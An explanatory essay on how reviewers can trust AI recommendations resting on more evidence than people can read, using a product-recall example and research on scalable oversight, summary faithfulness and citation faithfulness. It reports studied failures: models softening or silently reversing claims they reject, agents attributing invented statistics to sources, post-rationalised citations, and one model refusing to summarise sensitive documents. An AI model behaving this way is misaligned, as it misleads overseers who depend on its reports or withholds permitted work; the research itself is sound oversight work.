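# How AI systems can justify decisions that rest on more evidence than people can read

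## What does it mean to justify a decision when nobody can read the evidence?

AI systems can read far more records than any person could and recommend decisions based on them. The people responsible must then accept or reject a recommendation without having seen most of the evidence for it. Suppose a manufacturer's AI has read 1,000,000 complaint and repair records for an electric heater and recommends a recall because the power cord overheats. A person reading one record a minute would need about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight working years, to read them all. The company has perhaps two weeks to decide. People may suffer burns if it wrongly keeps the heater on sale, and an unnecessary recall would waste a great deal of money.

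The million records are the *evidence base*, the whole collection on which the decision rests. The AI has read it, but it is too large for any person to read. The *reviewer* is the person who must accept or reject the AI's conclusion without reading the evidence base, here perhaps the head of product safety. A *justification* is a set of reasons for accepting the conclusion. Most of the difficulty arises because a justification must be short to be useful to the reviewer.

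### Three questions about the AI's account

Suppose the AI hands over a two-page report that gives a count of 600 overheating cases, quotes forty records and ends with the recommendation. The reviewer can ask separately whether the report is accurate, whether it represents all the evidence, and whether the conclusion follows, because a report can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

A report is accurate if it matches the records it describes. If it mentions a fire where the technician noted only a smell of hot plastic, it is inaccurate, and the reviewer can see this by opening the record. Summaries do contain such errors. The count of 600 is harder to check because it covers the entire collection, so no single record could confirm it.

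An account can quote forty records accurately and still misrepresent the full million. The forty heaters might all have come from one production batch, or several hundred other records might list the cause as a cheap extension lead that customers had bought elsewhere. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A reviewer who checks the forty quotations and finds them all correct has learned very little about the other 999,960 records, and could learn more by reading a random sample of them.

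Deciding whether the conclusion follows requires inference. Six hundred cases may be many or few, depending on how many heaters the company sold and how often comparable heaters overheat. A warning and a free replacement cord might remove the danger just as effectively as a recall. The records may not include some of what the reviewer needs to know, such as the legal threshold for a recall or how much risk the company will tolerate.

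### Reasons for a conclusion and causes of it

A causal explanation describes what produced a conclusion, which is different from giving a reason to accept it. Philosophers draw a related distinction between "normative" reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, and "motivating" reasons, which the agent takes to favour the action and acts on (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*). A justification offers normative reasons, whereas a causal explanation of an AI's output might cite the data that most influenced it, or the internal computation, and leave open whether the output was right.

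Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, applies this distinction to credit scoring. Existing tools can show a rejected applicant that being 55 years old contributed 40% towards the rejection. This describes the scoring model and may help the applicant complain of age discrimination, but it doesn't justify refusing the loan. Górski draws a comparison with judges. People expect a judgment to set out the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not which of the judge's neurons fired or how the judge's mind wandered during the case. A court that relies on an expert witness also can't give as its whole reasoning that the expert had decided the matter, and Górski would hold a bank that uses a scoring system to the same standard.

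The comparison only partly fits the recall. A loan applicant knows their own income and debts and would notice a false statement about them. The reviewer doesn't know what a million repair records contain, so they would have trouble telling a well-made argument based on distorted facts from a sound one. Górski thinks language models could write the kind of justification he wants, but warns that they are prone to present false information as fact.

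For that reason, the causes of a recommendation still matter somewhat. Suppose the AI settled on a recall because its instructions implied that management wanted one, and looked for supporting records afterwards. The forty records might still be good evidence that the cord is dangerous. But the reviewer could no longer conclude that a system with a history of weighing large bodies of evidence well had weighed this one and favoured a recall.

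### A problem of quantity

Each of the million records is easy to understand. A typical one might read "cord hot to touch, customer unplugged unit, replaced under warranty". The reviewer could check any one record but not all of them, which is a different problem from having evidence that is too difficult to understand however long they spend on it.

Researchers in AI safety use the term *scalable oversight* for techniques that let people assess an AI's actions even when the AI is very capable and knowledgeable. Discussion of it often focuses on actions too subtle for humans to understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) argues that the more central case is an AI that takes many actions, any one of which people could eventually understand, but which would take too long to understand one by one. In that case, oversight is limited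 by the time people can spend on each action. More time per action lets them detect subtler problems, and a good technique improves oversight without requiring more hours of human work.

Shlegeris is writing about many actions, and the recall is one decision with many inputs, but the same arithmetic applies. In a 40-hour week, a reviewer could spend about a seventh of a second on each record, or read 2,400 of them (0.24%) properly. Strictly speaking, then, "nobody can read the evidence" is a statement about cost, because the manufacturer could hire a hundred people for a month to read every record. But no one would have read more than a hundredth of the evidence, and the head of product safety would now depend on a hundred human summaries instead of one from an AI. Reading everything would also take time, and Shlegeris notes that oversight in general can be good enough and still come too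 late.

The distinction between quantity and difficulty breaks down in extreme cases. Shlegeris concedes that overseeing a sufficiently subtle action would cost more than the whole project's budget. At that point, it makes no difference whether people could have understood the action in principle. A large collection of records can also be hard to understand even when each record is easy to read. If cords fail only when a particular connector meets a particular thermostat, and only in damp climates, no single record shows the pattern, and someone would have to consider thousands of them together to see it.

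Short of that point, a reviewer can still check parts of a body of evidence that is too large to read in full. They can settle a dispute about any one record by reading it. If the AI does not know which records they will open, any false statement it makes about a record could be caught. A reviewer who cannot understand the evidence has neither advantage.

### Why a mathematical proof is different

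In one recent case in mathematics, people rightly accept a conclusion even though nobody has read the argument for it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. It came with no paper for human readers, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

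*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Software of any size, however unreliable, can produce the proof, because the kernel rejects any wrong step. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, tells the audience of his slides, *Lean*, that they don't need to trust him or his automation and "only need to trust the small kernel."

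People confirmed the Riemann proof in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Rubinstein's working guide to it has reached 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

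People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contained a statement that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. But a formal statement can be wrong in small ways. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Someone might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

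Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the part that defines the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. OpenAI published some 290 results with Lean code, and Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

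No kernel can check a conclusion drawn from complaints and repair notes, even with more computing power. Getting from "smelled burning" to "the cord overheated" takes interpretation, because the second doesn't follow logically from the first. The recall also rests on a million reports, any of which may be mistaken, duplicated or dishonest, whereas the Riemann proof starts from three axioms.

An argument from evidence, unlike a valid proof, can also mislead people about its conclusion by leaving things out. No further theorem can undo a valid proof, so a mathematician who omits things from one misleads nobody about its conclusion. But the discovery that most of the burnt cords had been plugged into a faulty extension lead could overturn the case for a recall, even if every quoted record was true. Software can check parts of the AI's report, such as whether a quotation appears in the record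 it cites or whether a column of figures adds up, but deciding whether the heater is dangerous enough to recall still takes judgment.

### Believing what one cannot check

Long before AI, people relied on evidence they had not seen. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig notes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He proposes that a person B can rationally believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are that A has carried out the necessary inquiry and knows the subject. Hardwig does not count these reasons as evidence for the claim itself, and he holds that a chain of such reliance must end with someone who does have the evidence.

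His main example, a particle physics experiment at Stanford, is close to the recall in size. It produced about 2.5 million pictures. The physicists split into five geographic groups, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 of the kind they were looking for. One group spent about 60 person-years on its share, about a third of the data. The article had 99 authors and ran to three and a half pages, and many of them would not have known how a given number in it was obtained. Hardwig argues that if people can know only what they have personally checked, then nobody knows the result of this experiment or much else in science. He thinks it more sensible to accept either that people can know things through others or that a group can know something none of its members knows.

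Hardwig concludes that a layperson who recognises an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer to them. He allows exceptions where the layperson has grounds to think the expert is biased, dishonest or under pressure from colleagues. He also admits that someone who cannot follow an expert's reasons cannot tell whether that person really is an expert, except by asking other experts.

The main objection starts from that admission. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, interprets Hardwig, partly because of a later article, as holding that reliance on experts is necessarily blind, and replies that blind trust would leave the layperson with no rational justification. That is somewhat unfair to the 1985 article, whose formula requires B to have good reasons. But Hardwig does little to show where B should get them, while Goldman lists what a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments each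 presents, how many other experts agree, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, raises a related objection, that good reason to think an expert has good reasons is itself evidence for the claim. The dispute over the word "evidence" matters little to the reviewer, who on either view needs grounds for trusting this AI on this question.

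Goldman's sources of evidence are harder to use on an AI. Agreement counts for little when opinions are not independent, as with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, in Goldman's example. Agreement among ten runs of the same model over the same records could count for just as little. Goldman's novice also has two experts to compare, while the reviewer may have only one AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal when people are unsure, and that a record of success can make these systems seem infallible. Lange argues that a reliable AI's verdict should be treated as one weighty reason among others. He rejects the view that it should replace the user's own reasons because mixing in a less reliable party's judgment lowers accuracy. On his account, the user should defer by default, but withhold or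 revisit that deference when the question lies outside the domain where the AI has proved reliable, when the AI shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The last condition suits a reviewer who knows, say, that the factory changed its cord supplier in March and that no repair record mentions it. But the reviewer has almost no independent knowledge of what the records do contain, and so has little to check the AI's verdict against. A track record would help most there, but it is hard to build for recalls because a company issues few of them and cannot observe how many fires a withdrawn heater would have caused.

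## How faithful are AI summaries of very large collections?

The head of product safety will read two pages instead of a million records, so much depends on how well AI systems summarize. A *faithful summary* contains only what its source supports and leaves out nothing essential to the source's meaning. The best systems come close to this with a single short document, but they do much worse when they combine many documents, which they must do repeatedly to summarize a million records.

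### Summarising in layers

A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. *SCOUT* (2026) puts the limit at about a million for leading commercial models. If the average heater record is 100 tokens long, the whole collection is 100 million tokens, a hundred times that limit.

The usual solution is to summarise in layers. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) calls this hierarchical merging, and OpenAI summarised whole books in a similar way in 2021. The AI splits the million records into 10,000 batches of 100 and summarises each batch. It then summarises those summaries in groups of 100 and merges the resulting 100 summaries into one. Only the bottom layer comes directly from the records. If every summary is 500 tokens long, the bottom layer is one-twentieth the length of the records, and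 each of the two layers above is one-hundredth the length of the layer below it.

Suppose a record contains an important qualification, such as "customer was using an extension lead". If the qualification has a 95% chance of surviving each of three layers of summarizing, its chance of reaching the final summary is 0.95³, or about 0.86. At 80% per layer, the chance is 0.8³, or about 0.51, so roughly half of such qualifications would be lost.

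These figures are only illustrative, and they assume that survival at one layer is independent of survival at the others. In practice, some kinds of detail survive better than others. If half of all details always survived and the other half had a 60% chance at each layer, the average for the first layer would still be 80%, but 61% would reach the top instead of 51%. All the losses would come from the fragile half, which would lose 78% of its details. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) gives an idea of which details are fragile. When AI systems retold a story to one another in a long chain, the place, the organisation and the central figures survived, while hedges, quotations and qualifying language soon disappeared. After 100 retellings, telling the model to write for a human reader restored almost nothing.

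Layers can also hide a pattern that is spread thinply across the collection. Suppose 300 of the million records, scattered at random, mention an extension lead. Only about 3% of the batches will contain one, and hardly any will contain two. Each time, the AI sees one odd case among 100 records and reasonably leaves it out, so by the second layer the summaries no longer show that there were 300. The 600 overheating cases behind the recall could disappear in the same way. It would be safer to have the AI label each record from a fixed list of causes and have ordinary software add up the labels, because addition loses nothing between layers. But this would only catch the pattern if someone had put extension leads on the list.

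### Going back to the records

When an AI system summarizes a collection in layers, each written only from the summaries below it, higher layers cannot recover information that lower layers have lost. *ConCise* (2026) derives this from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that a text written only from a summary cannot carry more information about the original than the summary did.

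*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured this kind of loss in 56 simulated worlds. Models had to work out the rules of each world and write notes for a successor, and the researchers graded the notes fact by fact. All six models lost knowledge in the handover. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when the models wrote each summary from the original record.

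With a million records, the AI can't do this for the final summary because the records don't fit in its context window. Ou and Lapata warn that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify invented content. As a compromise, they fed relevant passages from the source back in when merging. This consistently gave better results than plain merging on legal and narrative texts, though they tested only Llama 3.1 models. The method also depends on finding the right passages, which is hard when the important ones are 300 scattered mentions.

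Another option is to use fewer layers and larger batches. A model that accepts a million tokens could read 10,000 heater records at once and would need only two layers. However, models become less accurate as their input grows. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the scores of 11 models fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between inputs of 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Their ability to combine information from different documents declined fastest, and the heater recall depends on that ability.

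Novels are the longest texts on which researchers have studied summaries closely. FABLES, a 2024 dataset, covered the faithfulness of book-length summaries. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared summaries by nine models with the Wikipedia plot summaries of 150 novels, the longest of which ran to 488,101 tokens. They matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. Wikipedia's summaries skipped 22% of chapters, and the models' skipped 27% on average when the models had the full text. GPT 5.4 skipped only 17%, even counting the summaries it wrote from the title alone.

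Most of the models also focused on endings more than the human writers did, and this tendency was stronger in larger models and when models had the full text. If a model did something similar with repair records in date order, it would give too much weight to the last few months. The manufacturer could test for this by shuffling the records and summarizing them again.

Hicke and colleagues measured which chapters the summaries covered, not whether the summaries were accurate. Studies of well-known books may also overstate how well models summarize, because models can draw on what they learned about those books in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that for a few works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, summaries from memory often scored better than summaries from the full text. A model won't have learned a company's private repair records in training. The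 heater collection is also about 200 times the size of the longest of the 150 novels.

A second model could check the summary against its source, but this checking also often becomes less accurate as the source gets longer. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell accurate summaries of novels from ones with errors, many of them planted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75.5% when the source was about 16,000 tokens long and 67% at about 100,000, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the other models also got worse, but DeepSeek-v4-flash improved from 78.5% on the shorter texts to 83% on the longest.

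### Invention, distortion and omission

A summary can be unfaithful in three ways. It can add something that isn't in the records, such as a fire. It can distort what is in them, for instance by changing "cord may have overheated" to "cord overheated". Or it can omit something that changes the meaning, such as the extension leads.

Omission is the hardest of these to detect. A reviewer can check a sentence in the report against the record behind it, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. Any summary of a million records must leave out nearly everything, so the reviewer has to decide which omissions matter. One way to make this precise is to list questions that can be answered from the source and count how many can't be answered from the summary. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) defines loss this way. The result depends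 on the questions chosen. If none of them is about extension leads, leaving extension leads out of the summary doesn't increase the measured loss.

Doctors have measured how often AI summaries invent or omit information when the source texts are short enough to read in full. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 450 clinical notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant but missing from the notes.

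The two percentages are shares of different totals, so they can't be compared directly. On average, each note had about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They classed 44% of the unsupported sentences and 17% of the omissions as major, but there were still more major omissions (286) than major unsupported sentences (84).

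These error rates are low for the field. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Asgari and colleagues' rates also varied with the procedure. In one experiment, they had the model extract a list of facts from each transcript before it wrote the note. This run produced 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions in 25 notes, up from 4 and 24 in an earlier run of 25 notes written directly from the transcripts. The extra step may have caused the increase, but the instructions to the model also differed.

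Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a way to test for omissions without searching the summary for the missing fact. They alter the fact in the source, leave the summary as it is, and measure how much less probable the summary becomes in the eyes of a language model. If a source states that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well, they change this to two thirds. A summary that repeats "three quarters" should now look much less likely, whereas one that mentions only "a large share" should hardly be affected. In symbols, the score for a summary S is

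Δ = ℓ(S | original source) − ℓ(S | altered source),

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the summary. A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact.

They tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair included a fact and the other left it out. When they averaged over several alterations of the same fact, the test ranked a random summary with an omission as more suspect than a random complete one 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts scored 64%, and guessing would give 50%. Altering an unrelated fact brought the result down almost to chance, which shows that the test responds to the fact in question.

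The test also responds to changes in wording that barely affect meaning. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in a source reversed the ranking of the two summaries. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such rewording, the figures fell to between 59% and 62%. Someone must also choose which fact to alter, so the test can confirm a suspicion about extension leads but won't reveal a problem nobody suspected. Because 300 records mention extension leads, changing one would probably make no difference. The manufacturer would have to alter all 300 and run every layer again.

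### Errors inside deep research agents

A *deep research agent* is an AI system that searches many sources over many steps and writes a cited report. Several AI agents within it pass text to one another, much as the layers of a summary do. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined AI-Q (made by Nvidia), MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which were the top three open-source systems on a public leaderboard. In each, "searchers" condense web pages, "researchers" write notes from the results, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report.

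They tested each agent only against the text it had received, and treated that text as correct. This shows where an error began, and it avoids comparing every sentence with hundreds of web pages. For each sampled sentence, a language model looked for all the supporting passages in the agent's input and then sorted any mistake into one of four types:

- *Hallucination*: the passages do not fully support the sentence.
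- *Uncited input reliance*: the sentence is supported only with the help of passages that had no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the passages have citations, but the sentence has none.
- *Insufficient citations*: the sentence cites some of the sources it needs but not all.

The researchers ran the three systems on 20 research questions and sampled up to about 200 sentences per agent. The table gives the share with any mistake. For snippets, which an agent copies word for word, a mistake means that the copying removed necessary context.

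| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying snippets from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all the results of a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Planning the report | 22.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

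Agents that worked on one document at a time made few mistakes, while most agents that combined documents made many. Some of these mistakes were only missing citations, but 79% of those in AI-Q's research notes were hallucinations, so over half of the sampled sentences went beyond what the agent had read. The method used to label the sentences agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

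The figures do not isolate the effect of combining documents, because the systems also use different models. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarise single documents, yet TrajectoryKit's error rate is about 16 times as high, which Hirsch and colleagues attribute to its weaker model. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, hallucinations made up a smaller share of the orchestrator's mistakes than of the researcher's, even though the orchestrator works from text that other agents have already rewritten. Model strength may also explain this, since both systems give the orchestrator a stronger model. In a layered summary of the heater records, nearly all the reading takes place at the bottom layer, so using a cheap model there would save the most money but could also reduce accuracy the most.

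Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in the finished reports to the agents that made them. The orchestrator made 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. These figures may overstate its role, because the tracing works backward from the final report and stops at the first agent found to have made a mistake. If two agents got the same sentence wrong, only the later one is counted. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations, and the orchestrator repeatedly attributed invented statistics to sources that did not contain them.

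They then tried two repairs on AI-Q separately. One replaced the researchers' notes with snippets from the sources that the notes cited, so that the orchestrator worked from original text. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Over 50 questions, each repair raised the share of claims supported by their cited sources from about 65% to about 70%, without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be well below or above five points.

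### When the model disagrees with the source

Some distortions are systematic. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models often soften or override a document's claims when these conflict with what the models learned in training. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short documents, averaging 264 words. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other a conflicting claim. Models then summarised each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate disclaimer.

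All 22 model versions tested reported claims they reject less faithfully than claims they accept, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully reported 99% of the claims it accepts and 66.7% of those it rejects. Larger models tended to do worse. In the Llama 3.1 family, the gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

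The models responded in different ways. Some softened the claim, changing "confirmed" to "claims". Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to summarise documents on sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, which a reader would at least notice. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, reported the opposite of what the document said in 46.9% of such cases, with no sign that it had done so. The figure was 6.2% before the model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that this training penalises a model far more for repeating a harmful claim than for misreporting a document. In a separate experiment, removing safety examples from the training data made a smaller model more faithful to documents on these subjects.

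They also tested seven models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. The models misreported between 37% and 46% of the posts, almost always by softening the claim rather than reversing it.

Most repair notes contain nothing that conflicts with what a model has learned. But a model might soften a customer's complaint that heater fumes had caused an illness if it had learned to treat such claims as myths. The researchers tested only single short documents, so the size of the effect in a large collection is unknown. If a model softened every such complaint, however, it would do so in all 10,000 batches, and the errors would not cancel out as random ones might.

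Telling a model to report the source faithfully helps only somewhat. Across fifteen models, the median improvement was 8.8 percentage points, and five models became less faithful. One of these, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported claims accurately but added a disclaimer, and the new instruction forbade disclaimers. Changing the training worked better. When the researchers rebuilt the training pairs so that the faithful summary was always the preferred answer, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

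## Do citations show what a conclusion rests on?

The head of product safety can't check the AI's report against a million records, but can open the records it cites. Suppose the AI writes that the cord overheats where it enters the heater, and cites record 412,077. The head of product safety opens the record and finds a technician's note about a cord scorched at that point, so the record supports the sentence. But the note doesn't show whether the AI wrote the sentence because of this record, or would have written it anyway and found the record afterwards.

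### Correct and faithful citations

A *correct citation* is one whose source supports the claim attached to it. A *faithful citation* is a correct citation to a source that the model in fact relied on when it made the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define faithfulness for systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. If a model makes a statement *s* and cites a document *a*, the citation is faithful when:

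- *a* is one of the documents that the model retrieved,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

In their example, someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents contains the answer, Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites that document. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and picked a document that matched. The reader sees the same text either way. In the second case, the model would have answered "Berlin" even if the document had named Munich. Such a citation is *post-rationalised*, which means that it is correct, because the document supports the claim, but the model would have made the claim without it.

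This hardly matters for Berlin, but it matters more in a large collection, where a search for supporting documents nearly always finds some. Suppose the AI has learned from published recall notices that heater cords usually fail at the plug, and writes that the cords on the company's heaters do too. If only one in 10,000 of the company's million repair notes reports a failure at the plug, the AI could still cite 100 notes, and each would satisfy a reviewer who opened it.

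### How often sources support the claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions, then checked the citations in the resulting reports. Software extracted each cited sentence and fetched the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence.

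For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. The share of citations that supported the specific facts was much lower, from 24% for OSS-120B to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.4, nearly every link worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject therefore still doesn't know whether the page supports the claim.

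Support also fell as the agents did more research. Onweller and colleagues gave two of the models limits of between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches, and measured the share of claims that the cited page supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
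| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were relevant. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many pages, which would fit the high error rates of agents that merge documents. But an agent that has read more may also make more detailed claims, and a single page is less likely to support every detail.

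The exact percentages may be off. A model judged the claims, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgments. It marked a claim as failed whenever it was uncertain. In the relevance test, it was given only 5,000 characters of each page. Onweller and colleagues don't mention such a limit for the test of specific facts, but if there was one, the model would have failed any claim whose evidence came after the cutoff. All the researchers work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy.

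*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a group mostly at Johns Hopkins University, tested 14 newer models under tighter conditions. The models were given sections of four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 invented clinical questions, and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotation alone was enough to support the claim.

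Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5 mini, the best model, the figure was 78.3%. In almost all of Opus 5's failures, the quotation supported part of the claim, as if it had written that a cord overheated after twenty minutes in a damp bathroom and quoted only "cord hot to touch". When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. So most of what Opus 5 had written was in the guidelines, but a reader could not have confirmed much of it from the quotations it gave.

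GPT-5 mini came first in this test but third from last in the PricewaterhouseCoopers test, where it had to find its own sources on the web. Here it received the right sections and only had to choose quotations from them. A citation score from one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do on a company's repair records.

### How often models rely on the sources they cite

A finished report doesn't show whether the model relied on the documents it cites, so researchers change the documents and ask the model again. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on something else. If someone adds irrelevant text to the model's input, the citation should not change.

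Researchers took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, and added them to other documents that gave no evidence for the claim. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the researchers had chosen the document at random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

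Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available.

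The researchers also measured how often the model cited each document with nothing planted in it. This control shows that a raw count can mislead badly. If the answer already cites a document for another claim, it will cite it again, and counting citations anywhere in the answer will make this look like post-rationalisation. For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so the planted words caused the whole effect. The citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

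Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model. The training, which rewarded final answers that matched a reference answer, did not detectably improve the agents' citations. One agent, R-Search, did 3.0 percentage points worse than the original model on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points, but not one of two or three. An agent earned the same reward whichever passage it cited, so it had no incentive to cite the one it had used. However, the agents had learned to run their own searches, and in this experiment they could use only five supplied passages, so the result might differ when they search for themselves.

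Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of these planting experiments. After the change, the cartoon summary did contain the words of the answer, and the model had been instructed to answer from the passages, so it may have cited the cartoon because it followed its instructions too literally. The experiments show that models match citations to wording, but not whether the answer itself came from the documents or from memory.

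In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model had used the passages it retrieved. They chose a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model reported the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. When the edited passages said the first iPhone came out in 1967, one model gave that date. When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model answered 1037, the true date, and cited two of the passages.

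Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of such claims came from memory. Among five models from the same family, the rate generally rose with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. It also depended on the size of the edit. The researchers tested two models with edits of several sizes. Moving a date by two to five years gave rates of 4.6% and 8.5%, while moving it by more than a century gave 16.3% and 17.6%. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so the smaller edits probably give the better estimate. An earlier version of the experiment had left the true value in some passage titles, and correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

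In the four larger models, claims from memory carried citations about as often as claims from the passages did. The researchers also tried to identify the claims from memory with software that scores how well a passage supports a sentence, but it did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so a test of support can't expose the problem. This is true in ordinary use, as the Berlin example shows, but it doesn't fully explain their result, because they had removed the true value from the passages. A good checker should have detected that the passage said 1866 and the answer said 1037. The failure may therefore be due as much to the small checking models they used as to the cause they give.

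They also built a detector to flag claims that came from memory, based on how confident each model was in a value before it was given the passages. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged had come from memory. One reason is that a model can take a fact from the source even when it could have produced it from memory. For example, one model followed the edited passages on 191 of the 220 claims it could have made without any passages.

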